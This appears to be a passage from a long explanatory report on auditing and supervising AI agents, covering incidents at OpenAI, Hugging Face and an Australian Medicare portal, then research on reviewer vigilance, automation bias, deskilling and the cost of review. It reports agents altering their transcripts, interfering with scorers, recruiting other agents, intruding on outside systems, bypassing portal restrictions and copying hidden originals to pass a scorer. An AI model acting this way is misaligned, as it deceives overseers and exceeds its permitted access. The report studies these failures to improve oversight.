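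The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had altered the record to show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but their automated search had missed some known cases, and subtler changes would be harder to find. An auditor who suspects tampering needs a second record that the agent cannot write to. Hugging Face's own logs served this purpose when OpenAI compared the credentials its agents had collected with those Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken.

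How OpenAI chose the transcripts also affected what the investigators could conclude. They first received about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set is useful for studying how an attack unfolded, but it can't show how many agents took part. On their third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

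A routine random audit might have exposed the attack sooner. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 700 attackers made up 1.4% of them, and a random sample of about 210 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognized only half of the attackers whose transcripts they read, the sample would have had to be twice as large. No person could have read that many long transcripts within a few days, so models would have had to do most of this reading as well.

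Hugging Face reviewed a smaller record more quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The commercial models the company tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. It switched to a model it could run on its own machines and advises other companies to choose one before they need it.

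The investigation at OpenAI was independent only within limits. OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions with the investigators, and these did not cover how well its safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text, though they report that all important omissions were marked. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of the wording. METR, which has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder.

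### How long discovery took

Three cases from 2026 show how long a fault can go unnoticed. All three arose while AI companies were testing their own models.

| Incident | When it happened | When somebody found it | When the company or victim disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, by OpenAI | 10 September to the government |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
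| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing past activity for misbehaviour. This was a success for after-the-fact audit, although discovery took 54 days if the date in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* is correct. The Australian government had not noticed the breach and will also investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

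OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the notice went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and that the agency took five more days to inform the national cybersecurity authority. More than a third of the 89 days between the breach and the authority being informed therefore came after somebody had found the fault, and a better auditor would not have shortened that part of the delay.

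Hugging Face was much quicker because it was watching its systems as they ran. It uses models to sort through security signals, and they flagged the intrusion within about two days. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, took a week longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It found the evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion only after an alert on 19 July about other activity.

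OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. According to its technical report on the incident, a team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They shut it down and closed the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the information was available and somebody had noticed it, but nobody had interpreted it correctly.

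The time from the first of Anthropic's incidents to disclosure was 91 to 120 days, depending on the exact date in April. These cases probably make audits look faster than they are, because the table includes only incidents that somebody found and made public, and the ones that took longest to find are the most likely to be missing. AI companies also keep fuller records of their agents than most of their customers do.

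### What an audit can still change

Whether a team can reverse a fault depends on how far its effects have spread. A team can restore a file from an earlier version or recover an overpayment. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the copying of four private collections of code. The Australian government can close its portal to the agent, but OpenAI has already seen what was in the files.

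Undoing an agent's work can also cause new faults. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it already completed, including payments. Ordinary payment software prevents this by giving each request an identifier and ignoring duplicates. But an agent writes its request anew each time, so a repeated request may not match the original. Before anyone restores an agent, the auditor needs a list of what it has already done to outside systems, and agent software often doesn't keep one.

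A repair also has to cover everything the agent left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found and used material the earlier activity had left in shared storage. Incomplete repair seems to be common on a smaller scale too. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged that the run had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. That figure partly reflects how they chose the runs, because a run that recovered would not have counted as a failure.

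Narrowing an agent's permissions protects against future faults, but it is hard to decide how far to go. After 5 July, OpenAI closed the specific weaknesses it had found, but the agents found others. After 20 July, it blocked the cybersecurity test completely and at first denied research agents all outside network access. By 25 July, it had stopped training and running the main model involved. A narrow fix is reasonable if an agent made an isolated slip while doing its task as intended, but not if agents are searching for ways around a restriction, because closing one route does not stop them from looking for others.

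The company can also change the model through further training. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that it had rewarded the model for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The scorer accepted the copy, so training made such behaviour more likely. An audit can identify faulty tasks like this one so the company can repair them before the next round of training. Penalising the model for faults that auditors detect is riskier, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead.

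Old records can also be used to test new checks. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the transcripts from the attack, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A fair test would also count its false alarms on transcripts of harmless work.

### Why the threat of an audit may not deter an agent

Audits can improve even the work that nobody inspects. An employee who knows that his manager reads one file in 20 may take care over all 20, because he can't tell which one she will read. He can weigh what he would gain by cutting a corner against what he would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. If he could lose his job, a small sample may be enough to keep him honest.

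It is not safe to apply this reasoning to an AI agent, which has no salary or career to lose. The session that produced a fault has usually ended before the auditor reviews the work, and in many systems the next session has no memory of it. The company can retrain or withdraw the model, but it should not assume that the model takes this into account while it works. Training against a fault can make it less frequent without any deterrence, but somebody has to detect the fault first.

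The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence of how agents behave when they expect an inspection. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They found another way to generate the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. This expectation held them back from submitting the answers, even though METR believes OpenAI had never set up such a check.

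But it did not make the agents honest. They put great effort into finding ways to fake the record, erase parts of it or interfere with the scorer, and the attack grew out of this work. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Some agents expected to fail because their transcripts already contained an improperly obtained answer. Others recruited them for risky experiments, arguing that they had nothing left to lose. A threat has little effect on an agent or a person who expects to be punished regardless.

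Most of these agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving an automated scorer, never a person. Agents doing ordinary office work might work more carefully if they expected an audit. A company could test this by telling agents in a random half of sessions that a person may inspect their work, then comparing the number of faults in each half. It would have to count the faults from records the agents cannot alter, because otherwise a lower count could mean only that the agents hid their faults better.

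## What long supervision does to attention and skill

An auditor's catch rate changes over time, although the sample sizes above assume that it stays the same. People miss a larger share of faults as a watch goes on and when faults are rare, and over months they may lose some of the skill they need to recognise a fault. Most of the evidence comes from radar, baggage screening, driving and medicine, so it indicates what probably happens to an agent's supervisor but doesn't measure it directly.

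### Long watches and rare faults

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, one small step each second, and press a key whenever it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed roughly 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that. The same decline in attention may explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

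Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist or baggage screener has an easier task in this respect, because the image stays on the screen until she moves on. A programmer who watches an agent's commands scroll past faces the same difficulty as Mackworth's volunteers. If she reads a diff instead, she can look again, and the rarity of faults is probably a bigger problem for her than the length of the session.

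Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed the effect of rarity by asking volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People may miss even rarer items more often. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

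People stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and answer "nothing there" more quickly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for two rare letters. In the ordinary blocks, the students missed 32% of the letters and had never looked at more than half of the ones they missed. A code reviewer who has opened 200 clean diffs may likewise close the next one before reading all of it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which could itself cause people to stop early.

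Some of the caution about raising an alarm is sensible. Suppose that a false alarm costs *F*, a missed fault costs *M*, and the supervisor thinks an item is faulty with probability *q*. Stopping the item is worthwhile if *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, which means

*q > F / (F + M)*

If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should stop any item with more than a 1% chance of being faulty. When one item in 1,000 is faulty, a warning sign ten times as common in faulty items as in harmless ones raises that chance to only about 1%, so the reviewer would be right to let items with weaker signs pass. But this doesn't excuse reviewers who never look at the part that contains the fault. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over the tendency to miss rare targets, so telling them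 how bad a miss would be is unlikely to remove it.

A better agent can leave fewer faults undetected even though reviewers miss a larger share of faults when they are rare. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, a reviewer checking 1,000 items would miss 35 faults if there were 500 (7%) and three if there were 10 (30%). The danger comes when a company removes other protections because it assumes the reviewer still catches 93% of faults, as she did when they were common.

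### Trusting the machine and taking over from it

A supervisor can also miss a fault because a machine indicates, or seems to indicate, that everything is fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that pointed out events they had to respond to, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of the students followed it, although the instruments showed it was wrong and the students knew the instruments were always right.

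Both errors can happen in code review. If an AI reviewer reports no problems, the person who reads the change next is in the same position as a student whose aid gave no alert. She may look less carefully than she would have without the AI reviewer, which reduces the gain from having two checks.

A person who has not been following the system and must suddenly take over has to work out what is happening before she can choose what to do. In a driving-simulator study that Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control. A gate avoids most of this problem because the system waits while she catches up. A switch gives her no such time, so if an agent is already deleting files, half a minute spent working out which ones may be too long.

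### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 involved several of these weaknesses. Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to monitor it and take control in an emergency. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's sensors and a camera that faced the operator.

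| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | First detects the pedestrian, and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian in an attentive driver's view | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
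| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash. This operator had about one second. She started to steer almost at the moment of impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

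The operator could take over quickly. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the first alert came a fifth of a second before impact. Uber had made the system pause for one second without alerting her because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. When the system could not handle an emergency, preventing a crash therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger herself.

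The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road during her previous lap. The NTSB found no sign that fatigue or drugs had impaired her. It named her failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less well as one comes to rely on it. One crash can't establish that complacency caused her distraction, since another operator might never have started the show. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and watching an empty road might have come to seem unnecessary.

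Uber could have noticed its operators' inattention before anyone died. It had cameras pointed at them, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car. The NTSB counted both among the company's failures. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time.

### Why automation leaves the hardest cases to people

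Uber gave its operator the task that its engineers had not yet managed to automate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the machine and to deal with whatever it can't do.
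2. The operator now rarely does the routine work. Her manual skill fades without use, and so does her feel for how the process behaves, because people acquire that by acting and seeing the result.
3. She has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is often something unusual. This takes more skill than the routine work did.
4. The more reliable the machine is, the less she practises and the rarer and stranger the cases that reach her. The most successful automation may therefore need the most investment in training.

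Bainbridge added that the first generation of operators hides the problem because they learned the work by hand. Many programmers who now supervise agents likewise learned to program without them. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never develop the knowledge they need to take over.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends on facts that it doesn't include. The first step describes a common practice that isn't inevitable, since engineers can choose to leave some routine work to people. The second step predicts that skill fades but doesn't specify how quickly or by how much. Those details matter because a company can ignore a programmer's losing a little speed over five years, but not her losing a fifth of her catch rate in three months.

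### Colonoscopists who had been using AI

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* appears to show a loss of about that size. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as she works. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software before and after the centres introduced it.

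*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found adenomas, polyps that can become cancer, in a smaller share of unassisted colonoscopies after their centres introduced AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

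However, the comparison was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The season may have differed too, because each period lasted only three months. The detection rate also can't show how often doctors found an adenoma when there was one, because nobody knows how many of the patients had one. If doctors had started to use AI for the patients most likely to have an adenoma, the rate in the remaining patients would have fallen even with no loss of skill. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

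A later Norwegian trial did not find this loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

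| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. The three doctors in that group with the lowest starting rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

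The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but changed their habits. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked the polyps for them. A doctor used to waiting for a mark may search less widely without the software.

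The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to what the Polish study found. These doctors had not benefited from the AI, so perhaps they had never relied on it. The researchers also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a loss limited to those.

The evidence for rapid skill loss is mixed, and it comes from people who kept doing most of the work themselves. A colonoscopist using AI still steers the camera, looks at the bowel and decides what to remove. A programmer who gives an agent a whole bug fix practises much less of her old job, so she could lose more skill than the doctors did, or lose it faster.

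### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and add that the supervisor's decline also affects the agent. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has five parts, some better supported than others.

| Claim | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can follow, so supervisors start to approve without reading | Experiments on long watches, rare targets and automation bias; programmers' own accounts | Good evidence, though mostly from other tasks |
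| Long use of AI wears away skill and critical thinking | The Polish study, but not the Norwegian one; early studies of people who write with AI | Mixed |
| People whose skill has faded stop fewer of an agent's faults | Studies showing that users take shortcuts, which do not measure a decline over time | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Developers train agents on approvals that people gave without attention | Developers commonly train models on human feedback and track how often users disapprove | Conjecture |
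| Training then favours output that is easy to wave through, which weakens attention further | People prefer chatbots that flatter them | Conjecture |

New interviews support the first claim. Participants told Dissanayake and colleagues that they adjusted their supervision to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention. But they also described approving commands without examining them, and some of their accounts suggest that supervision could slip without their noticing at the time, which would keep them from deciding to correct it.

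A supervisor's fatigue can create a feedback loop in an agent's training. Suppose an agent can report the same repair in two ways. One version lists every changed file, including an edited test, and the other says "fixed the order check; all tests pass". An alert supervisor would ask about the test. A tired one approves the short version at once and hesitates over the long one. If the developer counts quick approvals as signs of good work, training will favour the short version. This would happen even if nobody intended it, because the developer wants careful work but measures approval.

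Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give no example of an agent that went through it. They do cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. This is evidence that agents may mislead their supervisors, but not that they learned to do so from tired people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also mention that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. They take this as a sign that human feedback is becoming a less reliable corrective, but it would also weaken the loop they fear, since fewer careless approvals would reach the training data.

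Their slogan also goes further than the evidence because most of the studies behind it concern people who use AI, not people who supervise it. Reviewers practise many of the skills they need when they read an agent's code closely, run it and try to break it, but not when they just click "yes" 50 times. Handing work over to an AI probably damages skill more than supervising the AI does, although in most companies the same person does both.

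### Two objections

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that today's difficulties may pass as people adapt to agents, the way they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works through a long plan. They also cite users' reports of failing attention and a study that found reduced connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with AI. Finally, they argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt to them.

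None of these replies shows that people can't adapt. Reduced brain connectivity during a task may mean only that the task has become easier. People do adapt when they find out what they got wrong. In the laboratory study of silent defects, programmers did better after seeing their earlier results, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Search engines give fairly good feedback because users can usually spot a bad result within seconds. A supervisor who approves a loosened test may not hear about it for months, if at all, so time alone is unlikely to make her better at noticing one.

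The other objection is that better tools will solve the problem, through clearer explanations, fuller records and interfaces that direct attention to what matters. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools. But they reply that a person has to think critically to use an explanation, and they expect AI to weaken that ability. An explanation can also be wrong, or settle her view before she has thought for herself. And no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or give her knowledge she lacks.

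The evidence so far favours this reply. For example, the improved display in the last of the Magentic-UI trace studies did not help people recognise more wrong answers. The Tempe crash supports the objection, though. An alert a few seconds earlier might well have been enough, judging by how fast the operator had responded to the previous one. Tools seem most likely to help when they detect a problem themselves and alert the person in time.

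### Remedies that do not depend on willpower

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that developers and employers could take, including having the supervisor record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. In the example of the failing tests, the programmer might write "one change to the order code, none to the tests" before opening the diff. An edited test would contradict her note and be harder to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which making people think before they accepted an AI's answer reduced their over-reliance, though there are signs that users like such systems less. The method suits small repairs, but it would be harder to use when the programmer has no idea what a good solution looks like, which is a common reason to call in an agent.

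Breaks and rotation have older support. In Mackworth's research, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts shared between several people, and rotation between work with and without AI, but they report no trial of these measures with agents. Breaks can only reverse the effects of fatigue. Anthropic's testers did badly even early in their sessions, so rested people might still miss most dangerous commands. Rotation to unassisted work could do more over the long run, because it gives people the practice that Bainbridge thought they would lose.

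Another measure is to assign supervision to someone who does not gain when the work is approved. This would remove the conflict between roles that Sterz and colleagues described, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity still affected detection more than reward did. Better incentives may therefore help without solving the problem. Separation also has a drawback, since the person who requested the work usually knows best what it was meant to do.

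### Planted faults

Of these remedies, planting known faults among the real work has the most experimental support, and it is the only one that also measures how well a supervisor is doing. Many countries already require airports to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, she immediately learns that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

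Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted targets also help people detect real ones. In one experiment, 81 students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays, and in one block the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that always contained a letter. With these additions, the students found 74.4% of the letters in the ordinary displays, compared with 68.7% without them. False alarms stayed below 2%.

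The gain depended on what the researchers planted. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people had started to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the difference. If a company plants only dangerous shell commands, its supervisors may become better at spotting those but no better at noticing a loosened test.

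Planted targets helped even when nobody told the students about their hits and misses, apparently because the students came to expect more targets. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it the students did no better on the less frequently planted letter.

Results from other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and other researchers tried to keep people from missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each image, although that is a demanding comparison because a second reader is expensive. Becker and colleagues report that detection rose in airports that adopted planted images compared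 with those that had not. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how much of the benefit lasts. All of these studies concern images, and reviewing code or an action trace requires a different kind of reading.

Planting faults in an agent's work also takes some care. For action approval, the software can display a dangerous command that will never run, as Anthropic did in its experiment. In code review, somebody has to keep a list of the planted lines and remove any the reviewer missed before the code reaches a customer.

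The method gives only a rough measure of one person. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of *n* planted faults, the 95% margin of error is approximately

*1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n)*

Suppose she catches 10 out of 20. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 22 percentage points, so her true catch rate could be from 28% to 72%. A colleague who catches 14 out of 20 may be no better than she is. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 planted faults, and 5 points takes about 384. At one planted fault per working day, 96 would take between four and five months, and her catch rate could change in that time.

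A company can measure a team's average catch rate more precisely than any one reviewer's. If ten reviewers are each given 20 planted faults and catch about half on average, the margin of error for that average is about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to show whether a new interface or a rule about breaks has made a large difference, but the result should not decide whether a particular reviewer keeps her job.

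Planting faults also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find more faults when faults are more common. If a reviewer reads 500 changes a month and five of them are faulty, the base rate is 1%. Adding 20 faulty changes raises it to 4.8%. Her score therefore probably overstates the share of faults she would catch if the company stopped planting them, which is a reason for the company to continue once it has started.

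Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could turn such monitoring into surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people try to score well on it. The employer therefore has to count a reviewer's false alarms as well as the errors she catches. It is also more likely to get honest results if it responds to a run of misses by giving her a break rather than by recording them in her performance review.

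## The cost of supervision in hours and delay

Supervision takes working time, even before a company adds breaks, rotation or planted faults, and it can take more time than the agent saves. Someone who delegates a task has to specify it, review the result and sometimes repair it. Delegation saves time when

*time to specify + time to review + (chance of failure × time to repair) < time to do the task oneself*

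Suppose a task would take a programmer 60 minutes. If she delegates it to an agent, she needs 10 minutes to describe the task and 20 to review the result, and there is a 30% chance that she will have to spend another 40 minutes on repairs. The expected total is 10 + 20 + (0.3 × 40) = 42 minutes, so delegating saves her 18 minutes on average. She breaks even if the review takes 38 minutes, and if it takes 40, the expected total rises to 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task herself.

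The 42 minutes assume that she finds every failure. If she doesn't, the rule makes careless review look good, because she spends no time repairing what she hasn't noticed. Suppose that a 20-minute review catches 60% of the failures and a five-minute skim catches 15%. The expected total is then about 37 minutes with the careful review and 17 with the skim. But the skim lets a failure through in about 26% of tasks, compared with 12% for the careful review. The extra 20 minutes are worth spending if a missed failure later costs more than about two and a half hours. In a prototype it may cost nothing, while in a payment system it could cost days. (Her own code would contain faults too, which the 60 minutes leave out.)

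Whether delegating saves time also depends on whose time is counted. If a colleague does the 40-minute review, the programmer spends only 22 minutes, and delegating saves her 38. The team still loses two minutes. She therefore has a reason to delegate even when it slows the team, and she may never notice the lost time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people about pull requests written by AI. Since these became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These answers are impressions rather than counts, but they are consistent with authors passing some of the work to reviewers.

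### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge whether delegating saved them any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

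The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for the AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares equal about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and five of waiting. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were inactive for somewhat longer than without AI.

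The 9% of time spent reviewing AI output probably understates how long supervision took, because testing and debugging were counted separately and some of that work must have been checking what the AI had written. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the reviewing led to nothing they could use. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all of it and wrote the code himself. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

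These developers were unusually hard to help. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they needed little time to do a task themselves, and that time is the last term of the break-even rule. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. But they could tell which tasks suited AI, and it did not slow them down when they expected to save at least a third of the time. Someone with similar judgement and tools should therefore delegate only when the expected saving is large. The saving in the first example, 18 minutes or 30%, might not have been enough.

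The tools have improved greatly since the trial, which ended in June 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

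METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the experiment tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks he had to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

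METR's other estimates are higher and less reliable. A METR analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff estimated that the tasks they gave the agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The analysis relied on a model's guesses for the time without AI, and METR treats the result as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In METR's survey of May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

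Time was also hard to measure in the second experiment, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. The break-even rule still applies to their attention, but the number of tasks they complete in a day depends on how many agents they can keep running at once.

### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of robots that one person can control, and it can be used for agents too:

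*number of agents = (time an agent works unattended / time each needs from the person) + 1*

If an agent works for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can run (45 / 5) + 1 = 10 agents, because she has time to attend to nine others while the first one works. If each needs 20 minutes of attention, she can run about three.

This is a ceiling, because it assumes that she does nothing else and that the agents finish one after another. If two finish together, one has to wait. She also has to remember what each agent was doing, and if that takes another five minutes every time she switches, she can supervise five or six agents instead of ten. The formula leaves out the catch rate, so the number of agents rises as she spends less time on each, and becomes infinite if she spends none.

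At the start of 2026, only the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code ran for more than about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder. The median turn lasted 45 seconds. If each turn is followed by a minute of attention, the formula gives fewer than two agents per person. People who run many agents at once need tasks that take a long time to run but are quick to check, which is an unusual combination.

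OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. At these ratios, employees who did nothing but supervise could give each hour of an agent's work only about 19 minutes on average at OpenAI and 10 at Anthropic. In practice they have less time than that, because they also have meetings and work of their own.

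OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed, not how long the agent ran. A model classified the sessions, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

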